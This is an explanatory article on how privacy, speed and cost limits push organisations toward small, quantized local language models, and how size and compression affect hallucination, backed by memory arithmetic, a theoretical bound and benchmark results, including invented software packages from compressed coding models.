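# How privacy, latency and cost limits lead organisations to deploy less reliable AI models

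## Why confidentiality, speed and cost lead to smaller models

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts over an enormous amount of text until the program predicts the next token well. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, which ranges from a few hundred million to trillions among models in use. Larger models generally store more facts and handle harder problems.

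An organisation that wants to use a language model must decide where to run it. Staff can send their questions over the internet to a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose data centres run the strongest models available, called frontier models. The organisation can instead run a model on-premises, on servers it controls, or on-device, on the user's phone or computer. Most frontier developers do not release their models' weights, so an organisation that runs a model in either of these ways usually needs an open-weight model, one whose weights it can download.

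Hospitals, law firms, universities and phone makers that run AI models locally often end up with one small enough for a phone, a laptop or a single consumer graphics card. These models have from under one billion to a few tens of billions of parameters, and few organisations choose them because they give better answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the cloud gives access to models with hundreds of billions of parameters but adds network delay, needs a constant connection and exposes the user's data to the provider. A local model keeps prompts on the device and works offline, but it is limited by the available hardware. How small it has to be depends on whether confidentiality, speed or cost is the limiting constraint.

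### Data that may not be shared

People who put a question to a cloud model usually send the relevant documents with it, such as a clinical note, a contract or a personnel file, and the provider then holds that text at least briefly. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for Anthropic's strongest generally available model, the company keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, although eligible customers can arrange for it to keep none.

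For some data, this is also a legal problem. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of local models that hand hard questions to a person, cites European limits on sending health data abroad and American lawyers' duty to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into a self-learning AI tool. Neither rule bans cloud models outright. Vendors sign contracts that cover health data, and confidential computing (remote machines built so that their operator cannot read what they process) offers a technical alternative. But a contract requires legal review, an IT team and a budget for every query, and Alkiek and colleagues argue that many organisations lack these. They give the example of rural and independent hospitals, which adopt AI at lower rates than other hospitals.

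An organisation that must keep its data on its own premises can't use the closed frontier models, but this alone doesn't force it to use a small model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index of capability. A hospital with enough hardware could run one of those open-weight models and lose relatively little general ability. An organisation with less hardware would have to use a smaller model.

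Running a model locally does not by itself make the data safe. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a study of small models that extract relations from text, cautions that logging, disk security and telemetry (usage data that software sends back to its maker) still matter.

### How much memory a model needs

To answer at a usable speed, a computer normally has to hold all of a model's weights in working memory. The space they take follows from simple arithmetic:

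memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. A byte has eight bits, so a model with 3 billion parameters takes 3 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 6 billion bytes, or 6 GB.

Two techniques make models smaller. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size, but it also reduces the number of values each stored number can take from 65,536 to 16. The software therefore rounds every weight to one of a few levels, usually with a separate scale for each small block of weights, and this rounding can change what the model writes. Distillation reduces the number of parameters. A developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, though the smaller model's size limits how closely it can do so.

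| Parameters | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |

On a phone with 8 GB of memory available for a model, the 3-billion-parameter model barely fits at 16 bits per weight and fits easily at 4 bits. The 27-billion-parameter model does not fit at 4 bits, because it needs 13.5 GB. At 2 bits it would need 6.75 GB, but each weight could then take only four values.

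A model also needs memory for the conversation itself. It stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, so that it does not have to compute them again. This "KV cache" grows with the length of the text. A model with 28 layers that keeps 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 16 bits, uses about 115 kilobytes per token. At 8,000 tokens, the cache takes up roughly 0.9 GB, more than half as much memory as the 3-billion-parameter model's weights at 4 bits.

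The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the same 8 GB limit as this example in its *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* for phone-sized models. A model qualifies if its quantized weights and the cache for about 8,000 tokens fit in 8 GB together. This limit is generous for ordinary phones. In Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), an engineer who builds models for phones warns that an app on a phone with 8 GB of memory cannot reliably use more than about 2 GB before the system shuts it down. Even the 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would leave only half a gigabyte of that for everything else. Users also have to download the weights, and the engineer expects few to accept a very large file.

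A phone's manufacturer has more freedom than an app developer because it controls the operating system and can install the model in advance. Even so, the basic on-device model in Apple's 2026 line-up has only 3 billion parameters. Apple's more capable phones and computers can run a model with 20 billion, although a model's weights normally all have to fit in working memory. Apple stores the full model in flash storage, where a phone keeps its photos, and loads only the 1 to 4 billion parameters that suit the request. Flash is too slow for the device to swap weights at every token, so the model selects a set when it first reads the prompt and updates it only occasionally. The devices send heavier requests to larger models in data centres, and the largest of these models runs on Nvidia processors in Google's cloud.

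More memory per phone would loosen the limit, but memory is getting more expensive. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, reports that memory costs have risen more than 300% in a year and forecasts that they will keep rising until at least 2028. The engineer at Separate Concerns notes that Google's Pixel 11 Pro has less memory than the Pixel 10 Pro.

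### An answer within seconds, or without a network

Speed is the easiest constraint to misread because it can count for or against a local model. A local model avoids the network, which a cloud request has to cross in both directions. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this adds a variable delay, which makes response times unpredictable. Long documents and video make the problem worse because they take up bandwidth, which someone has to pay for. Without a connection, a cloud model can't be used at all.

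A drawback of running a model locally is that local hardware is slow. For each new token, the processor has to fetch every weight it uses from memory, so a model with three times the weights takes roughly three times as long per token on the same phone. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) reports measurements on an iPhone 17 Pro, with a prompt of 1,024 tokens and an answer of 256. A model with 2.6 billion parameters took 8.0 seconds and 2.3 GB of memory, while two models with 9 billion parameters each took more than 25 seconds and 6.9 GB. At exactly 4 bits per weight, the weights alone would take 1.3 GB and 4.5 GB. The rest is mostly working memory and the extra space needed because "4-bit" builds store some weights with more bits. Some models run faster because they use only part of their weights for each token. One model of about 8 billion parameters, which activates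 around a billion at a time, finished in 5.7 seconds.

The 9-billion-parameter models fit the 8 GB limit, but someone who wants a quick answer may not wait for them. Alkiek and colleagues give examples of a clinician consulting a model between patients, a customer-service agent on a live call, and a voice assistant on a phone.

A short time limit also limits what a small model can do. Many recent models improve their answers by first writing out a long chain of reasoning, and every token takes time. One 3-billion-parameter model in the tests by Artificial Analysis wrote 14 tokens per second on the iPhone, or about 850 in a minute, and most of its reasoning did not finish within that minute. Someone who needs a fast answer from a phone therefore gives up both the larger model and much of the smaller one's reasoning.

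### A limited budget

Cloud providers charge by the token. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. A hospital that used it to summarise 1,000 letters a day, with 3,000 tokens in each letter and 500 in each summary, would pay $24 a day for input and $20 for output, or about $16,000 a year for one routine task. That sum would be negligible for a large hospital but noticeable for a village practice or a legal aid office.

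An organisation that runs a model locally pays for machines, electricity and maintenance staff instead of paying per token. The price of the machines climbs steeply with the size of the model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the hosting company Yotta Labs (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, the formula gives a size of 1.4 terabytes, and the download is 1.56 terabytes. The chipmaker AMD describes a way to run K3 on a single server with eight of its data-centre processors, each with 288 GiB of memory, but Moonshot recommends 64 processors or more. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues built a chatbot for students at MacEwan University in Canada. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), they consider K3 and two other large open-weight models out of reach for most institutions. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models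 for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) describes the memory and hardware demands of large models as potentially prohibitive for dental schools and small research networks.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. *OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal assistants that run on the user's own machine, gives the same range for current open-weight models on everyday assistant tasks. Epoch AI cautions that the lag may be longer in real use, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. General benchmark scores also don't show how often a model makes things up.

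The constraints limit organisations most when they combine. A clinic with confidential records and no money for servers has to use a small model. If it had a large budget, it could buy the eight-processor server, and if its records weren't confidential, it could pay a cloud provider for the few questions that matter most. Anyone whose model must run on a phone also has to use a small one.

### What a weaker model may get wrong

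The most important error here is hallucination, in which a model presents as fact a statement that is false or that its source text does not support. Hallucinations read as fluently as correct answers, so the reader gets no warning.

How likely a smaller model is to make an error depends on the task. A model must answer a closed-book question, such as "What is the usual dose of this drug for a child?", from its weights alone. The number of parameters matters directly here, because the model cannot supply a fact that training did not store in its weights. In a grounded task, the answer is in text supplied with the question, as when a doctor asks which dose a particular discharge letter prescribes. The model then needs to read the text accurately and add nothing.

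The MacEwan University chatbot runs on Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. The model is unlikely to have learned the university's rules on postponed exams, so when a student asks about them, the software searches the policy documents for the six passages closest to the question and gives them to the model with an instruction to use nothing else. Farinas and colleagues chose a model they could host themselves for privacy and ease of deployment. They also chose it because a downloaded model stays the same, whereas cloud providers revise and retire theirs. They run it on a commercial hosting service, so students' questions leave the campus but don't go to an AI company.

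Lacking knowledge and inventing answers are separate failings, because a model can also decline to answer. Artificial Analysis does not expect small models to answer obscure questions correctly, only to decline the ones they can't. It therefore defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that gets 40 questions out of 100 right, gets 45 wrong and declines 15 has a hallucination rate of 45 out of 60, or 75%, while its wrong answers as a share of all questions are 45%. The two figures can move in opposite directions, so anyone comparing a small model with a large one needs both.

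Suppose a clinic's local model summarises a patient's notes and includes an allergy that isn't in the notes. How much more often does this happen than it would with the best model on the market? Did the duty of confidentiality leave the clinic no better option, or could it have had one for more money or effort? Who should answer for the mistake: the developer of the model, the managers who installed it, or the doctor who signed the summary?

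## Model size and invented facts: the theory and the measurements

A model with fewer weights can store fewer facts, and many small models give a false answer when they lack a fact instead of saying "I don't know". Guo and Li (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They prove that, under a common way of scoring a model's confidence, the most efficient use of limited memory is to keep all the true facts and accept some false ones along with them.

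### How many bits a fact costs

The theorem concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as phone numbers and biographical details. A model can't work these out, so it has to store them. A hospital might have 1,000 employees, each with a four-digit phone extension. Of the 10 million plausible statements like "The head of radiology is on 4417" (1,000 employees times 10,000 possible extensions), only 1,000 are true.

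Guo and Li treat the model as a system that gives each such statement a score between 0 and 1. The score is the model's confidence that the statement is one of the facts it learned. In this setting, a hallucination is a false statement with a high score.

Let P describe how often a fact receives each possible score, and let Q describe the same for false statements. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far P differs from Q:

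KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over all scores s, of P(s) × log₂(P(s) ÷ Q(s))

P and Q are the distributions of scores that a model gives to facts and to false statements. The KL divergence between them is zero when they are identical and grows as the model separates facts from false statements better. The theorem applies when facts are rare among plausible statements. For any set of limits on the model's errors, the smallest KL divergence among the pairs P and Q that meet those limits is a lower bound on the memory the model needs, in bits per fact. With enough facts, some design comes arbitrarily close to that bound.

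The simplest case is a model that answers only yes or no. Suppose it must say yes to every fact it learned, and it also says yes to a share e of the false statements. P puts all its weight on "yes" and Q puts a weight of e there, so the sum has a single term, 1 × log₂(1 ÷ e). With 10 bits per fact, the model accepts one false statement in 1,024, or about 0.1%. With 5 bits it accepts 3.1%, and with 4 bits 6.25%. Each lost bit doubles the number of false statements it accepts. Carter and colleagues proved this special case in 1978 for a kind of compact database called a filter.

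Even a model that accepts only 0.1% of false statements accepts many of them, because false statements far outnumber true ones. In the hospital, the model with 10 bits per fact accepts about ten wrong extensions for each employee, and the model with 4 bits accepts about 625. Storing a four-digit extension in full takes 13.3 bits.

A thought experiment with an endless numbered list of random rules shows where the formula comes from. Each rule accepts one plausible statement in 16 and rejects the rest. To store ten facts, someone goes down the list until a rule accepts all ten. Each rule has a (1/16)¹⁰ chance of doing so, or one in 2⁴⁰, so the search takes about 2⁴⁰ tries, and that rule's number is about 40 bits long. The model has to remember only that number, which is 4 bits per fact. Because the rule is random, it also accepts one in 16 of the false statements.

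### Inventing less by forgetting more

A model can also save memory by giving up some of its facts. Let f be the share of learned facts that it rejects. The KL divergence then has two terms:

bits per fact = (1 − f) × log₂((1 − f) ÷ e) + f × log₂(f ÷ (1 − e))

With f = 0.5 and e = 0.001, the first term is 0.5 × log₂ 500, or 4.48, and the second is about −0.50, for a total of 3.98 bits. So a model with 4 bits per fact can recognise every fact it learned and accept 6.25% of false statements, or it can fail to recognise half of those facts and accept only 0.1% of false statements.

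The exchange is so favourable because the search can stop at the first rule in the list that accepts any five of the ten facts. Each rule now accepts only one statement in 1,024, but there are 252 ways to pick five facts out of ten, which makes a suitable rule much easier to find. That rule's number in the list has about 42 bits, or 4.2 per fact, and the number of bits per fact falls towards 4 as the number of facts grows.

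| Memory per fact | False statements accepted if the model keeps every fact | False statements accepted if it forgets half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 25% | 1.6% |
| 4 bits | 6.25% | 0.1% |
| 5 bits | 3.1% | 0.02% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | under 0.0001% |

A developer who shrinks a model's memory must therefore accept more invented facts, more "I don't know" answers to questions the model could once have answered, or both. Forgetting some facts does not entirely prevent invention, because the memory needed to reject every false statement grows without limit as the number of plausible statements grows, unless the model rejects everything.

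Ordinary training pushes models towards inventing facts. Developers commonly score a model's confidence with log-loss, a penalty of −ln(c) when the model gives a confidence of c to a true statement and −ln(1 − c) when the statement is false. Guo and Li find that a model with limited memory does best under this penalty by giving the same high confidence to every fact and to a share q of the false statements, and zero confidence to all the others. This takes log₂(1 ÷ q) bits of memory per fact, so q depends only on how much memory the model has per fact.

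In the idealised case, discarding a small model's less confident answers does not filter out its inventions, because the model gives the false statements it accepts the same confidence as the facts. Suppose the model has 4 bits of memory per fact and the software withholds half of the accepted statements at random. Half the facts are lost, and 3.1% of the false statements still pass. That is about thirty times the 0.1% that a model with the same memory could have achieved if its training had allowed for forgetting from the start.

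### From the theorem to real models

To see whether real networks behave this way, Guo and Li trained very small ones, with about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Most strings outside the set scored near zero, but some scored as high as strings in the set, as the theorem predicts. The networks needed about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the error rates they reached. When Guo and Li gave more weight to recognising facts, the networks recognised more of them but also accepted far more false strings.

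A second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, an ordinary language model with 2 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model had to learn 10,000 identification numbers, either random ones or the ISBNs of real books, and distinguish them from invented ones. The invented ISBNs used real publishers' prefixes. Across twelve runs, the model came within 14% to 22% of the minimum. Its earlier training helped it learn faster but did not improve the trade-off between memory and error.

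In the small networks, each parameter stored close to 2 bits. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had already found that figure in experiments on knowledge capacity, first reported in 2024. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters could hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and one with 397 billion could hold about 99 gigabytes.

These are rough ceilings, because a language model also has to store grammar, reasoning and other things that reduce its training penalty more than a rarely mentioned fact does. In the experiment with Qwen3.5-2B, which adjusted only a small set of added weights, each of those weights stored 0.17 to 0.27 bits about the numbers. In the theorem, memory means the memory a model devotes to a set of facts, which nobody can work out from its file size.

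The theorem also simplifies by treating every statement outside the learned set as false and by assuming that facts have no pattern at all, although a model can infer some answers to a doctor's or lawyer's questions from general principles. It describes a model that judges finished statements, whereas a chatbot has to write its own. So it can't predict what share of answers a model of a given size will invent. It does establish that perfect data and training would not remove the trade-off. Supplying a document that contains the fact would remove it, because the fact no longer has to fit in the model's weights. Guo and Li give this as the reason document search reduces hallucination.

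### Measuring recall and invention

The most useful measurements for comparing model sizes come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test built for Artificial Analysis. Its 6,000 questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in fields such as health, law, business and software engineering. Another language model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is again the share of incorrect replies among all those marked incorrect, partially correct or not attempted.

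The test also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0, so a model with a negative net score scores lower than a program that never attempts an answer.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes an October 2026 revision of the test, which removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so scores are comparable only within one version. Developers could have trained models on the public questions, but across 86 models the public and private parts of the test gave almost identical results.

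A small model can have a lower wrong-answer share (wrong answers as a share of all questions) than a large one. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 questions. The large one guesses whenever it is unsure, while the small one usually declines to answer.

| Invented figures | Large model that guesses | Small model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 100 |
| Wrong | 350 | 150 |
| Declined | 50 | 750 |
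| Hallucination rate | 350 ÷ 400 = 87.5% | 150 ÷ 900 = 16.7% |
| Wrong-answer share | 35% | 15% |
| Wrong among the answers given | 350 ÷ 950 = 37% | 150 ÷ 250 = 60% |

The small model produces fewer than half as many false statements as the large model, but a user who gets an answer from it is more likely to be misled. The small model creates less work if someone checks every answer, but its rare answers are more dangerous than the large model's if nobody does.

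### Scores for models of different sizes

Artificial Analysis (2026) observes a strong relationship between the size of open-weight models and the share of questions they answer correctly. In the Qwen3.5 family, the model with 4 billion parameters answers 12.8% of the questions correctly and the one with 9 billion answers 14.7% (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.5 small models*, 2026). The largest model in the family, with 397 billion parameters, reaches 30% (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B*, 2026).

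The hallucination rate, by contrast, rises with model size, from 80% for the smallest of these three models to 82% for the middle one and 88% for the largest. This means the largest model is a little more likely to make something up when it can't answer a question. It still gives fewer wrong answers overall, 62% against 70% for each of the other two, because there are fewer questions it can't answer. The hallucination rate alone would make it look like the least reliable of the three.

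The table below gives results on the original version of the test. The wrong-answer shares are calculated from the other two columns by multiplying the share of questions not answered correctly by the hallucination rate.

| Model | Parameters | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2 billion | 8% | 22% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | 12.8% | 80% | 70% |
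| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 14.7% | 82% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 35 billion | 19% | 50% | about 40% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397 billion | 30% | 88% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not published | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% |

The scores for Qwen3.6, a later generation of the same family, come from Doubleword, which hosts models and republishes Artificial Analysis's results. This model has less than a tenth of the parameters of the largest Qwen3.5 and recalls considerably less, yet it gives about a third fewer wrong answers because it declines to answer far more often. Size can't explain this result, because parameters limit how much a model can recall, and what it does when recall fails depends largely on its training.

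MiniCPM5-2B, a phone-sized model with 2 billion parameters, goes much further in the same direction. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempts only 29% of the questions, while Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's strongest public model when tested in September 2026, attempts 93.4%. As a result, MiniCPM5-2B answers slightly fewer of the questions wrongly, 20% against 24%. But as in the invented example, more of the answers it does give are wrong, about 70% compared with about a quarter of Fable 5.1's.

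Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that an even smaller relative, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on the test in August 2026, at 1%. Its net score of −1 was the best among models of its size, which Artificial Analysis attributes to its declining most questions, where other models below 2 billion parameters tend to guess. But a program that always declined would have scored higher, at 0. A buyer who picked the model with the lowest hallucination rate would have got one that rarely invents answers but is of almost no use for looking up facts.

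A larger model can be less reliable than a smaller one from the same developer, as Google's open-weight Gemma 4 family shows. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) gives net scores of −24 and −20 for the two smallest models, E2B and E4B, which have 5.1 and 8 billion parameters. The two largest, with about 26 and 31 billion, score −48 and −45. Since the net score is correct answers minus wrong ones, the 31-billion model must have answered at least 45% of the questions wrongly. To give that many wrong answers and still score −20, E4B would have to answer 25% correctly, which is more than any phone-sized model in this section manages. An organisation that bought a better graphics card to run the larger Gemma would get a model that reasons better but gives more false answers on questions like these.

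### Models that fit on a phone

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis published a comparison of 41 compressed models that fit the 8 GB limit. It tested each model with weights at 4 bits or fewer, as a phone would run it. Four of the five tests covered using software tools, following exact instructions, science and mathematics, and the fifth was AA-Omniscience. Liquid AI, whose own LFM models were in the comparison, measured speed and memory, but Artificial Analysis ran the five tests itself.

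The small models scored much higher on tests of reasoning than on a test of recall. One version of Qwen3.5 9B answered 79% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, and Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, solved 96% of a set of competition mathematics problems. On AA-Omniscience, the best of the phone models answered 15% correctly. The science questions offer four options and reward working through a problem, whereas AA-Omniscience mostly tests whether a model has stored the answer. A manager who tries out a small model on reasoning problems may greatly overestimate how many facts it has stored.

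The models differed much more in how they handled the other 85% or more of the questions. LFM2.5-2.6B had a hallucination rate of 21%, which puts its wrong-answer share at about a fifth. Nanbeige4.2-3B had a rate of 67%, and the two versions of Qwen3.5 9B had rates of 76% and 99%, the latter meaning that the model almost never declined to answer. LFM2.5-2.6B tied with Nanbeige4.2-3B for first place overall because of its low hallucination rate. On the other four tests alone, three models would have ranked above it.

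Some of the answers counted as inventions may simply be unfinished. Artificial Analysis marks an answer as incorrect if the model uses up its allowance of 16,000 tokens before reaching a conclusion. Qwen3.5 9B in its reasoning mode ran out on 29% of its attempts across the five tests, which could account for part of its rate. Phones often allow less than a quarter of that many tokens. When Artificial Analysis limited each answer to what a phone could generate in a minute, the overall score of Qwen3.5 9B fell from 61 to 14 and that of Nanbeige4.2-3B from 63 to 18.

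### The distance to the frontier

Claude Fable 5.1 is a frontier model that often guesses when it doesn't know the answer, so a comparison with it understates what an organisation gives up by avoiding the cloud. A better comparison is Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was released at the end of October 2026 and led the revised version of the test that autumn. Artificial Analysis gives it a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of 4%.

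On the same version, Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B* reports that the largest Gemma answers 20% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 86%, which means it answers about 68% of all questions wrongly. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma does slightly worse, with 18% correct and 70% wrong, based on the figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 26B A4B*. At 4 bits per weight, the larger model takes up about 15 GB, so it fits on a good consumer graphics card. An office that runs it locally to look up facts would get roughly fifteen times as many wrong answers as it would from Gemini 4 Carbon.

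That ratio comes from deliberately hard questions, and both models would make fewer errors on everyday ones. It also depends heavily on which local model the office chooses. A model that declines to answer as readily as MiniCPM5-2B would answer fewer than one question in ten, which would remove most of the difference in wrong answers but leave the difference in correct ones. Using a small machine therefore does force a loss of knowledge, but the large number of confident errors is partly due to choices made by the developer who trained the model and the organisation that picked it.

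### When the answer is in the text

The theorem suggests that size should matter less when the model is given the facts. Vectara, a company that sells document search, ranks models by how often their summaries of a text contain something the text does not support. CodingFleet, which sells access to AI models, reported results for several models from the first half of 2026. GPT-5.4 Mini had a rate of 5.5%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-5.5, a larger and more expensive OpenAI model, and 12.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

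The order is the reverse of what one would expect from model size. CodingFleet also reports that reasoning modes raise the rate two- to threefold, which would put the strongest models at a disadvantage here if they were running with long reasoning. This evidence is second-hand, comes from a seller and covers models since replaced by newer ones. It is also of little use for judging very small models, because all three models run in the cloud and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.4 Mini. A model with 3 billion parameters could still do much worse. Still, the figures are evidence against assuming that the most capable model is automatically the most faithful to a document. A clinic that wants summaries of its own letters could choose the wrong model if it relied on a ranking based on closed-book questions.

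### How quickly small models improve

Epoch AI's estimated lag of 6 to 12 months suggests that an organisation with modest hardware can gain general ability just by waiting, but the wait for stored facts looks much longer. Between the previous generation's 4B model and Qwen3.5 4B, the score on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability rose from 18 to 27, while correct answers on its AA-Omniscience test went from 12.7% to 12.8%.

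Alibaba's largest open-weight models did gain knowledge between the same two generations. Artificial Analysis reports that their correct answers rose from 22% to 30%. The models also grew from 235 to 397 billion parameters. Two pairs of models from one developer are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that each parameter can store only a limited amount of knowledge, and that better training methods improve reasoning more than storage.

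Developers can improve a model's ability to decline questions more easily than its recall of facts if they can't give it more memory. The hallucination rate fell only from 84% in the older 4-billion-parameter model to 80% in the newer one, but MiniCPM5-2B reaches 22% with half the parameters. An office whose computers can't hold more than 4 billion parameters can therefore expect next year's models to reason better and, if developers train for it, to invent fewer facts, but not to recall many more drug doses or court rulings.

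## Compressed coding models that invent software packages

An office whose computers can't hold a model at 16 bits per weight can often run a quantized copy, which the model's developer may never have tested. In *Secure or Suspect?* (Haque, Lin and colleagues, 2025), compressing a coding model with half a billion parameters to 4 bits per weight raised the share of non-existent software packages among those it suggested from 41% to 96%. A model with 14 billion parameters deteriorated far less.

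### How quantization rounds a weight

The simplest method is rounding to the nearest level. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, a study from the chipmaker Intel, split the weights into groups of 64 and give each group its own scale. For b bits per weight:

scale = largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign ÷ (2^(b−1) − 1)

stored number = weight ÷ scale, rounded to a whole number

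The divisor in the first line is 127 at 8 bits and 7 at 4 bits. An 8-bit number can take 256 values, from −128 to 127, and a 4-bit number only 16, from −8 to 7. When the model runs, the computer multiplies each stored number by the scale and gets back roughly the original weight. The scale takes 16 bits, which adds a quarter of a bit to each of the 64 weights.

In a group of five weights whose largest is 0.70, the 4-bit scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. Dividing by the scale turns the weight −0.31 into −3.1, which rounds to −3 and converts back to −0.30. The weight 0.04 becomes 0.4, which rounds to 0, so its value is lost. At 8 bits the scale is about 0.0055, and rounding changes no weight by more than 0.003.

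| Original weight | After 8-bit rounding | After 4-bit rounding | After 4-bit rounding, with a weight of 3.50 in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| −0.31 | −0.309 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.52 | −0.518 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One unusually large weight, or outlier, makes rounding less accurate for the rest of its group. If a weight of 3.50 joins the five, the 4-bit scale rises to 0.50. Two weights then round to zero, and −0.31 and −0.52 round to the same number. Smaller groups confine the error to fewer weights but need more scales, which take up memory. Even with groups of 64, 4-bit rounding turned 16% of the weights in a 0.6-billion-parameter model into zeros, and 3-bit rounding turned 35% into zeros.

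More sophisticated compression methods reduce the harm. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to offset the error so far. AWQ finds the weights that the model multiplies by large numbers and protects them, because errors in them affect the output most.

All these methods work on a finished model, so anyone who has downloaded one can apply them. In quantization-aware training, the developer rounds the weights during training. At each step the software computes the model's output with rounded weights, measures the error and applies the correction to an unrounded copy. The weights can then settle at values that rounding hardly changes. This training takes data and a lot of computing, so a small organisation usually gets such a model only if a developer has already made one.

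### Packages that do not exist

A package is code published for others to use. In the programming language Go, a programmer installs one with a short command that includes the package's web address, often on the code-hosting site GitHub. The address has to be exactly right, so recommending a package mostly tests how well a model recalls stored facts. A model that gets any part of the address wrong has invented a package.

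Haque and colleagues tested five coding models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They ran each at full precision, at 8 bits and at 4 bits, using a common software library called bitsandbytes to round the finished models. The prompts came from three places:

- 5,435 tasks based on programmers' questions on the website Stack Overflow
- 974 tasks from MBPP, a collection of Python exercises, which they reworded to suit any language
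- 1,746 descriptions of packages from a curated list of Go software, which they had GPT-4o write

The researchers sent a request to the address of every package a model suggested and counted the package as invented if they got no page back. The hallucination rate here is the number of invented packages divided by the number suggested, so replies that suggest no package don't affect it.

These are the rates for the Stack Overflow prompts:

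| Parameters | Full precision | 4 bits | Packages suggested at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.6% | 96.1% | 8,431 |
| 1.5 billion | 46.2% | 62.9% | 7,550 |
| 3 billion | 33.3% | 92.1% | 1,568 |
| 7 billion | 34.0% | 10.2% | 1,655 |
| 14 billion | about 30.5% | 37.1% | 682 |

At 8 bits, the smallest model's rate of invented packages rose only to 43.0%, and the rates for the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters changed by about two percentage points or less. On the MBPP prompts, the smallest model's rate rose from 53.6% at full precision to 98.8% at 4 bits. Haque and colleagues recommend 8 bits for most uses and extreme caution at 4 bits.

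They also write that quantization consistently increases package invention, but their own data show both increases and decreases at 8 bits. The 1.5-billion-parameter model invented packages slightly less often on Stack Overflow prompts, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model's rate on MBPP fell from 53.6% to 49.2%. The evidence that 4-bit quantization increases invention is much stronger, at least for small models.

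### Why an invented name is dangerous

Trying to install a package that doesn't exist usually produces an error message and a minor delay. But anyone can publish code under an unclaimed name, so an attacker who notices that models keep recommending the same non-existent package can create it and fill it with malicious code. The next programmer who follows the recommendation installs that code, which can then spread to every program that depends on theirs. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

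The attack depends on models repeatedly inventing the same package names. Haque and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 models by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, which found that almost 20% of the packages the models suggested for Python and JavaScript did not exist, and that models tended to repeat the same false names. Checking that a package exists before installing it helps only until an attacker registers the name. A company is better protected if it installs only packages that its own staff have approved.

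Real packages can be unsafe too. Haque and colleagues checked the real packages that the models suggested against a public database of known vulnerabilities. For the 7-billion-parameter model on Stack Overflow prompts, the share of these packages with known vulnerabilities rose from 12.9% at full precision to 19.6% at 4 bits. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, it fell from 12.5% to 11.0%, so these results don't show a consistent effect of compression.

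### How far the result can be trusted

The oddest result in the table is that compression reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's share of invented packages from 34.0% to 10.2%. At full precision, the model suggested 4,185 packages, of which about 2,760 existed. At 4 bits, it suggested 1,655, of which about 1,490 existed. The compressed model invented far fewer packages, about 170 instead of 1,420, but its correct suggestions also fell by nearly half.

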